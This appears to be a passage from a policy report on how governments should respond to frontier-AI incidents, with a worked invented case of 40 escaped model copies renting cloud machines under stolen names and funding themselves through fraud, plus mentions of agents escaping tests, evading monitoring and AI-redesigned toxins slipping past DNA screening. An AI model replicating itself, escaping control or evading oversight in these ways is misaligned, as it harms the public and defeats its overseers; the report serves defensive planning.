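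Owners can act only if somebody warns them, but a warning can also reach attackers. PHP's programmers told suppliers about the patches in advance so that everyone could release them together. The details leaked two days early, one company released its patch ahead of time, and the foundation had to rush. Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. A short private warning to suppliers and essential services is still sensible. But once attackers have the details, secrecy mainly keeps the remaining owners uninformed, so officials should immediately publish what to look for and how to protect a system.

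### An AI-assisted outbreak

If somebody has used AI to make a pathogen, most of the response is ordinary public health work. The anthrax letters of 2001 were a deliberate attack, but health officials took the usual steps of identifying the bacterium, finding out who might have breathed in spores and advising about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. Fewer than half completed the full course, and better follow-up would have helped no matter who had sent the letters.

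Surveillance can find an outbreak before patients fill hospitals. In 2022, routine sewage tests in London found poliovirus although no one had reported a case of paralysis. The health service then offered children aged one to nine an extra vaccine dose. Such tests usually look for known viruses. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar ones by reading all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more and produces far more data to interpret.

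New vaccines take months to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccine to finish full trials won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. Until a vaccine is ready, a country has to rely on masks, ventilation and spare hospital beds. If these measures lengthen the doubling time from 10 days to 25, cases grow 16-fold over 100 days instead of 1,024-fold. Jackson also argues for preparing to get through this early phase, and adds that stronger biosecurity would help against natural diseases even if nobody ever used AI to create a pathogen.

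Two measures depend on how the pathogen was made. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which can stop other people who have the same written method from repeating the attack. They can add the new sequence to their screening lists within hours and search past orders for the person who bought it. Screening has gaps because it is voluntary in much of the world and AI can disguise a sequence. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned toxins had evaded screening software. After a repair, the software still missed about 3% of the toxins most likely to work.

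The developer's logs can also help doctors treat victims. If the culprit asked a model how to make a bacterium resist a particular antibiotic, doctors need to know that day. Investigators will want to keep the logs secret, so a plan should specify who passes the medical details to hospitals.

### Making copies expensive to run

Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. Together, they are hard to eradicate. If responders can't find every copy, they can still try to make each one cost more than it earns.

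Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy of the AI rents a machine for $48 a day and makes $60 a day from fraud or small online jobs. It saves $12 a day, so it takes 10 days to save the $120 it needs to set up another copy. If its account lasts 20 days, it produces two new copies, and the swarm grows. If the cloud company closes the account after 8 days, each copy produces 0.8 new copies on average, and the swarm shrinks. Payment companies can have an even stronger effect. If they block a quarter of a copy's income, it earns $45 a day and can't pay its rent.

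Banks already check who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers too. Online job sites and shops could ask for more proof of identity when an account behaves oddly. Most of the accounts they flag will belong to honest people, including some without the right documents, so it makes sense to limit spending on a suspicious account before closing it.

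An agent could get around these checks by paying someone to open accounts, as money launderers do. The bigger gap is that the checks miss copies running on hijacked equipment, since those copies pay no rent. Internet providers and device makers have to find the infected machines and help their owners clean them. Financial checks would probably shrink a swarm without ending it, much as they limit ordinary fraud.

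### What to tell the public

People will ask whether they are in danger before officials know the answer. In a useful first statement, officials say what they know, what they don't, what people should do now and when the next update will come. During the PHP episode, the government might have said that attackers were trying to use the flaws, that it knew of few break-ins but could have missed some, and that anyone who couldn't update a website that day should take it offline. Officials who admit uncertainty at the start can revise their advice later without seeming to retreat. They are also better able to answer critics who say they exaggerated if little damage follows.

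False claims can spread while officials are silent. After a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a false name for the attacker and a false claim that he was an asylum seeker spread online within hours, and riots followed. Police said the name was wrong, but because the attacker was 17, they couldn't publish his real name until a judge allowed it three days after the attack. That rumour didn't need AI, which mostly makes convincing fakes cheaper and faster to produce. In May 2023, an apparently AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in US share prices before local firefighters said there had been no explosion.

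Forged official orders may be the most dangerous fakes in an AI emergency. A fake order to disconnect could close a hospital, and a fake all-clear could lead operators to reconnect infected machines. Operators should confirm any such order by calling a number they already have. Jackson also warns that criminals may pose as government staff after a disaster, so the government's first statement should say that officials will never ask for passwords or payment.

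### Whether resilience makes drastic measures easier to order

Gruetzemacher argues that preparing society for a shutdown makes leaders more willing to order one, because they know that people will still have food, medicine and heat if containment requires cutting networks or power. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work.

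The rule for acting on an alarm shows when this argument holds. It sets the threshold probability for acting at the cost of acting divided by the loss averted. If a national network shutdown costs $20 billion and averts half of a $200 billion loss, the threshold is 20%. If offline payments and hospital fallbacks halve the shutdown's cost, the threshold falls to 10%.

But the same preparations reduce the harm from the incident itself. If they cut that loss from $200 billion to $120 billion, the threshold is about 17%. If they cut it to $80 billion, the threshold rises to 25%, and a shutdown becomes harder to justify than before. The country has less to fear, but this isn't the result Gruetzemacher predicts. Resilience makes drastic containment easier to authorise only if it lowers the cost of the response by a larger proportion than the loss from the incident. Food stocks that help people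 through a shutdown may do this, but better defences against the attack itself may not.

He also expects resilience to deter a hostile AI, because the AI would be less sure of winning. This assumes that the AI weighs its chances and knows about the preparations, and nobody has tested either assumption.

Jackson argues for resilience on different grounds. The sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever their safety devices, and Jackson expects the same of AI agents. He argues that countries that lose less to these accidents will keep more of the benefit from AI. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5% lower costs from incidents eventually overtakes the leader.

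How soon a rival catches up with the leader depends heavily on how bad the incidents are. Suppose the leader gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $90 billion to incidents, while its rival starts three years later and loses 5% less to incidents. The rival catches up after nearly 10 years. If incidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, catching up takes 243 years. Jackson's case is therefore strong only if incidents are frequent and damaging.

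The cost of preparing is a serious objection to both arguments. Spare equipment and trained staff sit idle in most years, and Jackson notes that a firm may hold back on preparing if an incident could still spread to it from less careful partners. Governments can start with fallbacks that also help in storms and ordinary cyber-attacks, because the case for these doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

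The other worry is that resilience will make people less careful about prevention. Levees can have this effect, because people build more houses behind them. A developer might likewise release a riskier model on the grounds that hospitals and banks can cope. Jackson says he isn't arguing against prevention, but that won't change a developer's incentives if other people pay for the fallbacks. Charging developers for part of the preparation would help. No fallback can make up for an incident that kills a large part of the population, so governments have to rely mainly on prevention for those.

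### Bringing services back

Gruetzemacher would restore government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains first, but he assumes that earlier preparation has covered other needs. Without that preparation, responders have to restore whatever a service depends on before the service itself.

| Order | What returns | Check before reconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power, and the phones and radios that repair crews use | Only the operator can send commands to the equipment |
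| 2 | Water, emergency calls and urgent hospital care, by hand where necessary | Staff can return to manual working if the system fails again |
| 3 | Log-in systems and clean backups | The backup is older than the first intrusion, and all passwords are new |
| 4 | Payments, and deliveries of food and medicine | Balances and orders match independent records |
| 5 | Other services, including AI agents | Each agent gets back only the access it needs |

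Log-in systems need to be restored before most office computers, which rely on them to decide whom to let in. The shipping company Maersk learned this in 2017, when the NotPetya worm wiped almost every copy of its central log-in records. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline before the worm arrived. Maersk used that copy to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Planners can get the same protection by deliberately keeping a copy offline.

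A Rapid7 executive told ITPro that, after the PHP patches, version numbers were unreliable and outside scans produced both false positives and false negatives. Teams therefore have to inspect their own machines to check that they are safe. A server patched on the first day could still contain an intruder from 17 October, and so could any backup made since.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until tests show that the threat is gone. Operators can then reconnect them in small groups, so that a mistake affects only one group. Replacing the networks and computers would give more certainty, but he thinks a government would do it only after a near-existential disaster. Systems may still hold bad data after the threat is gone. Jackson expects that after an AI-caused power cut, crews would spend their time clearing "information debris" from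 the power company's management systems, rather than the fallen trees they would clear after a storm.

### Compensation and independent investigation

Both the incident and the government's response will cost people money. If a shop had to close because the government cut its network, a small fixed payment within days would help its owner more than full compensation after years in court. The government could later recover the money from the developer if it had been careless.

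Insurance can cover part of the cost if incidents stay modest. Jackson recalls fears that insurers would stop covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they couldn't estimate future losses. In 2002, Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. US nuclear law goes further by requiring every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. A similar pool for frontier AI would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety, and would ease some of the worry about weak prevention.

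Investigators need to establish what happened while the records still exist. ExecutiveGov reports that the proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, with Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, as co-sponsor. The board would establish the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It couldn't regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

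That protection should make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, and American air accident investigations work in a similar way. The board's place inside CISA is less reassuring, because the board might have to criticise CISA itself, for example if a government network was compromised because agencies had followed CISA's patching deadlines and the deadlines were wrong. The Homeland Security Department, which includes CISA, dismissed the members of an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese break-ins at American telecoms companies. Fixed terms for board members would make another such dismissal harder.

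The bill also requires a majority vote before the board opens a case. This would keep the board from investigating every incident in the news, but members could avoid an awkward investigation by not voting for one. Congress could make an investigation automatic above a certain level of harm, or whenever a government has ordered a shutdown. The bill should also cover control incidents that involve no hacking. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

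## Moving between stages, with a worked incident

The government should usually plan to run containment and mitigation at the same time. For example, a hospital may be restoring its records after an attack while engineers are still looking for the AI agents that carried it out. If officials wait for containment to fail before they warn hospitals, the hospitals will have no time to prepare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning essential services and helping them patch their systems takes 10 days and costs $20 million. Suppose also that containment has a 10% chance of failing on day 5, after which attacks cost $100 million a day until that work is finished. Starting the work right away instead of on day 5 avoids $500 million of damage if containment fails. This saves $50 million on average, well above the $20 million cost of the work.

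Companies overlap their work in a similar way. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs and restricting access. It widens these measures over the next day while it works on a permanent repair, which takes longer. Gruetzemacher puts containment before neutralisation. He accepts that recovery can begin once a threat is contained, but says it will be harder if the threat still exists.

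One stage should still take priority, because engineers and officials can't do everything at once. Changing stage means changing which aim they are assigned to first. Whoever is left continues the other work.

### Triggers for changing stage

| What responders observe | What it suggests | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The reproduction number stays below 1 | Containment is working | Copies may be hiding, or people may be searching less |
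| The reproduction number stays above 1 despite fast removal | Delay should take the lead | A better search may be finding old copies |
| New copies appear with no known source | Part of the chain is missing, so officials should prepare for delay | Poor logs may hide the source |
| Somebody publishes the weights | Delay should take the lead at once | The file may be fake or incomplete |
| A restriction costs more than the harm it still averts | Officials should replace or lift it | Those who pay for it may complain more loudly than those it protects |
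| Defences are ready | Delay can end | A patch may exist that few owners have installed |

Health officials have set numerical thresholds for some of these triggers. Before easing Covid-19 restrictions, WHO's *Public health criteria to adjust public health and social measures* (2020) advised, countries should look for a reproduction number below 1 for at least two weeks, the longest incubation period of the disease. They should also look for at least 80% of cases coming from known clusters and enough hospital capacity to absorb 20% more patients. Officials were to check these criteria every week, by region if possible.

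The questions will apply to AI, although the numbers won't. WHO's warning that a trend means little if the testing method has changed will also apply. If responders double their search effort, they may find more copies even while the true number falls, so they should record the effort next to every count.

Some events should trigger escalation before they cause damage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten incidents. Under the criteria, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation. They argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They escalated five incidents, assigned a lesser alert to two and discarded three. Because they chose the incidents and designed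 the criteria themselves, the exercise is better for finding gaps than for showing how often the criteria would be right.

A trigger can also come too late. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, has a five-level warning scale. At level 5, corrective measures don't work and few options for containment remain. A government that waited until level 5 to move on from containment would have wasted the time before then. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* suggests a more practical test of whether accountable people can stop an AI's unauthorised actions in the time available, whatever the AI intends. Responders can check this by ordering a stop and looking at independent records to see whether the activity ended. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an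 hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

Some evidence suggests that containment is a realistic first aim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents could not make one that would survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. But METR expected this to change substantially within months. Its conclusion also concerns a company's own systems, where the company can search every machine.

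### An invented incident, from the first hour to the sixth month

A cloud provider in the United States finds a file on a rented server that matches an American developer's unreleased model, which is skilled at cyberattacks. The copy running there has been posting on a page it shares with other copies. The page lists 40 running copies in the United States, Germany and Australia, with their start dates, but doesn't identify the machines they run on. The copies rent machines under stolen names, so a provider has to match each copy to an account before stopping it.

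The dates show that the copies spread at the rate used earlier to illustrate the reproduction number: each makes 0.5 new copies a day and lasts 3 days, so their number grows by half every generation. If providers check the identity of anyone renting a powerful machine, they can find copies sooner and cut their average life to 1.5 days. The reproduction number then falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and a generation lasts 1.5 days:

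expected copies after *n* generations = 40 × 0.75^*n*

This drops below one after about 13 generations, or roughly 20 days. The table assumes that faster removal begins while there are still about 40 copies, and that the US government has named a lead official in advance.

| Time | What is known | Who decides, and what | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The file matches the unreleased model | The developer's engineer on duty cuts the laboratory's outgoing connections, and the provider isolates the server and saves its memory | The match proves false |
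| Hour 6 | 40 copies in three countries, with a reproduction number of 1.5 | The lead official asks US providers for faster removal and identity checks. German and Australian authorities order the same. The US cybersecurity agency warns hospitals and utilities | The copies turn out to depend on one account that a single company can close |
| Day 6 | About 13 copies, as predicted | The lead official keeps containment in the lead | There are still 40 or more, or over a fifth of new copies have no known source. Either would put delay in the lead |
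| Day 10 | About 6 copies. Identity checks cost honest customers $5 million a day | Ministers keep the checks | A cheaper check finds copies as quickly |
| Day 20 | The expected number is below one | The lead official keeps every measure in place | Nothing yet, because a copy could easily remain |
| Day 51 | No copy found since day 27. The developer has closed the route by which the weights got out | Ministers lift the identity checks in Australia, then in the other countries with their governments' agreement | A new copy appears in Australia |
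| Month 3 | The checks have ended without a new outbreak | The developer's senior leaders resume work on the model, with the government's agreement | A replay of the escape gets past the new controls |
| Day 171 | Nobody has found a copy for 144 days | Ministers end the emergency, and the cybersecurity agency keeps watching | An unexplained copy, or a search that has missed test files |

The decision at hour 6 is the most urgent. If the three countries had taken three days to agree on it, there would have been 60 copies, and the expected number would have dropped below one about five days later.

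The decision on day 10 will probably be the least popular, because six copies sound like a small problem. But if the checks ended and copies again lasted three days, six copies would grow back to 40 in about two weeks, and even a single copy would reach 40 in about four weeks.

Day 20 isn't the end because copies can remain even when the expected number is below one. The chance that any remain is at most the expected number, which falls to 0.01 after 29 generations, or about day 44. If the model is right, responders could then be 99% sure that no copies are left. In this example, they find another copy on day 27 and restart the count. A chain that starts with one copy takes about 16 generations, or 24 days, to fall to an expected 0.01 copies, so they would reach 99% on day 51. This assumes that the copy was the only one left and that responders would find its descendants as quickly as they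 found the others.

### If the weights are published on day 5

By day 5, about 15 of the original copies remain. Somebody then posts the weights on a file-sharing network, and thousands of people download them by evening. Because the plan names publication as a trigger, the lead official makes delay the main aim within the hour and tells ministers afterwards. The official would reverse the decision only if the file proved fake or unusable.

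Responders still remove the original copies, which may be attacking someone. But the copies' reproduction number no longer predicts the spread, since anyone with the file can start another copy. Cloud providers refuse to run the file, and websites remove links to it. The developer lets many more defenders use the model to find flaws, because criminals can now get it anyway.

In week 4, the cybersecurity agency reports that 90% of essential services have installed the patches. Ministers decide to end the identity checks because the defence they were waiting for is mostly in place. They would have ended them sooner if somebody had made a version that ran well on ordinary computers, because the checks would then have gained little time. From then on, mitigation is the main response, and the services that acted on the warning at hour 6 have had a five-day head start.

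### If what escaped is a written method

In the other branch, investigators find 40 posts containing instructions that make ordinary public models carry out the same attacks. There are no copies of a model. At hour 6, nobody knows how many people have read the posts or whether the instructions work reliably.

The developers of hosted models test the instructions and decide to block requests that use them. The lead official prioritizes delay while they do this, but would switch to mitigation if the instructions also worked on an open-weight model that criminals could run themselves. On day 2, website operators have to decide whether deleting the posts is worth the attention it may draw.

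The reproduction number is no use as a trigger here, because people remember a post after it is deleted. By the sixth month, ministers can end the emergency if attacks using the method have fallen to a level that ordinary security teams can handle. Developers can keep blocking the instructions indefinitely, since this takes little effort.

| Measure | 40 copies on servers | Weights published | Written method |
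|---|---|---|---|
| Stop copies on rented servers | The main measure | Useful for copies already found | No use |
| Scan for the weights file | Finds exact copies | Works until somebody alters the file | No use |
| Check who rents powerful machines | Speeds up removal | Slows people without their own machines | Little use |
| Block requests to hosted models | No use, because the copies run their own weights | No use | The main measure if the method needs a hosted model |
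| Warn essential services and patch flaws | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Prepare to work by hand | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Save evidence and look for the source | Essential | Useful | Useful |

The last three measures still apply under both changes, but most of the containment measures do not. This is a practical reason to begin mitigation on the first day, before anyone knows which kind of incident it will become.

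### The 72-hour proposal

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post from August 2026, sets out a different timetable for the first three days. Xiyue calls it an "early-stage proposal" meant to attract criticism, and describes its four periods as shifts in emphasis rather than strict phases.

| Period | Xiyue's emphasis | The worked incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | The laboratory saves evidence and, where possible, pauses access to the model | The developer and provider save evidence and isolate the first server |
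| Hours 6–24 | An independent evaluator checks the laboratory's account | Three countries speed up removal while investigators check the facts |
| Hours 24–48 | Experts diagnose, and officials decide on restrictions and warnings | The restrictions and warnings are already in place |
| Hours 48–72 | Officials explain the incident to the public | Officials update the public, and about 23 copies remain |

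The biggest difference is when officials act. If the governments in the worked incident waited from hour 6 to hour 48, the 40 copies would grow to about 51, a tolerable increase in exchange for better evidence. If the copies doubled every six hours, there would be 5,120 by hour 48. Xiyue's timetable therefore suits a hazard that grows slowly, or one that the developer can still switch off.

Xiyue seems to have the second kind in mind. The first-day questions are whether the model produced a new, working exploit, whether it evaded monitoring, and whether an outside user received the information. These suit the branch with the written method better than the one with copies on servers. The timetable would also fit Ortega's proposed 24-hour limit for notifying a government, since officials would know about the incident by the time Xiyue wants them to decide.

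The best part of the proposal is that it separates the people who diagnose an incident from those who decide what society should tolerate. Xiyue wants experts to pass on their disagreements and confidence levels, so that officials don't receive a tidier account than the evidence supports. A government could adopt this arrangement at hour 6 as easily as at hour 24. But it would need its own rules for changing and ending measures, because the proposal doesn't go beyond the first three days.

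### How changes of stage go wrong

Officials can hold on to containment for too long, as the UK did in March 2020. The Australian state of Victoria had a similar problem during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Australia moved from delay to containment on 22 May. By early June, Victoria had over 1,000 cases, and its staff could no longer investigate every suspected one, according to *The Spread of Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 in Victorian School Children in 2009*. The state moved to the "Modified Sustain" phase on 3 June. *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Influenza Community Transmission Was Established in One Australian State* later concluded that the virus was already spreading in Victoria when scientists first identified it in North America in April, so containment had probably failed before it began.

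The early signs are a growing backlog, slower removal and more cases with no known source. Shortages matter too. Catton, Druce and colleagues (2011), in *Reality Check of Laboratory Service Effectiveness during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Victoria, Australia*, found that the laboratory's greatest challenges were too few staff and too few test chemicals. Australia's national plan had expected all states to change phase together, but Victoria moved first. An AI plan should let the United States move to delay while Germany stays in containment, if copies are spreading only in the United States.

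Lifting restrictions too early is the opposite mistake, as when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 and agents got out again within a day. One early sign is that managers set a restart date before investigators know the cause. Another is that the count falls while fewer people are searching.

A stage can also become a public label. Ministers may then delay a change because leaving containment sounds like defeat, or change several measures at once because the label has changed. *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* describes how the UK stopped both tracing cases and requiring a laboratory test for each one when it moved from containment to treatment on 2 July 2009. Testing every case was no longer sustainable, but if officials handling an AI incident stopped counting copies when they left containment, they wouldn't know whether delay was working. They could count a sample instead. Officials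 can avoid much of this problem by announcing each measure with its own reason and end condition, and using the stage names mainly among themselves.

Some responses have no end condition. An early sign is that officials renew a restriction and nobody can say what result would end it. The problem may be the trigger. Gomez and colleagues found that continuous, worldwide harm always meets a test based on whether harm crosses borders, so escalation becomes meaningless. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Responses to published model weights need this kind of trigger because the number of copies will never return to zero.

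### When to stand down

Ebola offers a precedent for deciding when an outbreak is over. WHO recommends waiting 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period, as *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* explains. But simulations in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) showed that 42 days was too short and too sensitive to unreported cases. The paper proposes a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last detected patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* also explains that a fixed quiet period ignores how many cases go unreported, and that ending measures at the right time can save substantial costs.

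An AI has no longest incubation period, because a copy can lie dormant for as long as its disk works. Planners can instead use the time people take to notice a problem. TechRadar reported that the false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days. The quiet period in the worked incident is twice that, or 144 days. This is cautious, because people looking for copies should find them faster than people who don't know there is a problem.

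Costly restrictions can end earlier than the emergency, as the identity checks did on day 51. Before ending the emergency itself, officials should be able to confirm that:

- Nobody has found a new copy during the quiet period, and the search has not slackened.
- The search works. Responders can plant harmless test files on rented servers without telling the search teams, then count how many they find.
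- The cause is gone. The US practices of October 2026, as summarised by National Law Review, include replaying the agent's actions to check that the new controls would have caught them. If the incident began in training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.
- Essential services could cope if the hazard returned.
- A named official has accepted the remaining risk in writing and stated what would reopen the response.

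The second check will miss any copy on a private disk that nobody scans. If each weekly search finds 90% of the test files, a copy stored where the searches look would have only a one in 1,000 chance of escaping three independent searches. Because a copy elsewhere could survive undetected, the cheapest measures, such as scanning cloud servers for the file, should continue after the emergency ends.

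The first condition has to change for published weights or a written method. Officials can set a level of attacks that essential services can handle without emergency help, and stand down once attacks have stayed below it for, say, eight weeks. If attacks later rise above that level, officials should reopen the response with mitigation as the priority, because containment was already impossible when they closed it.
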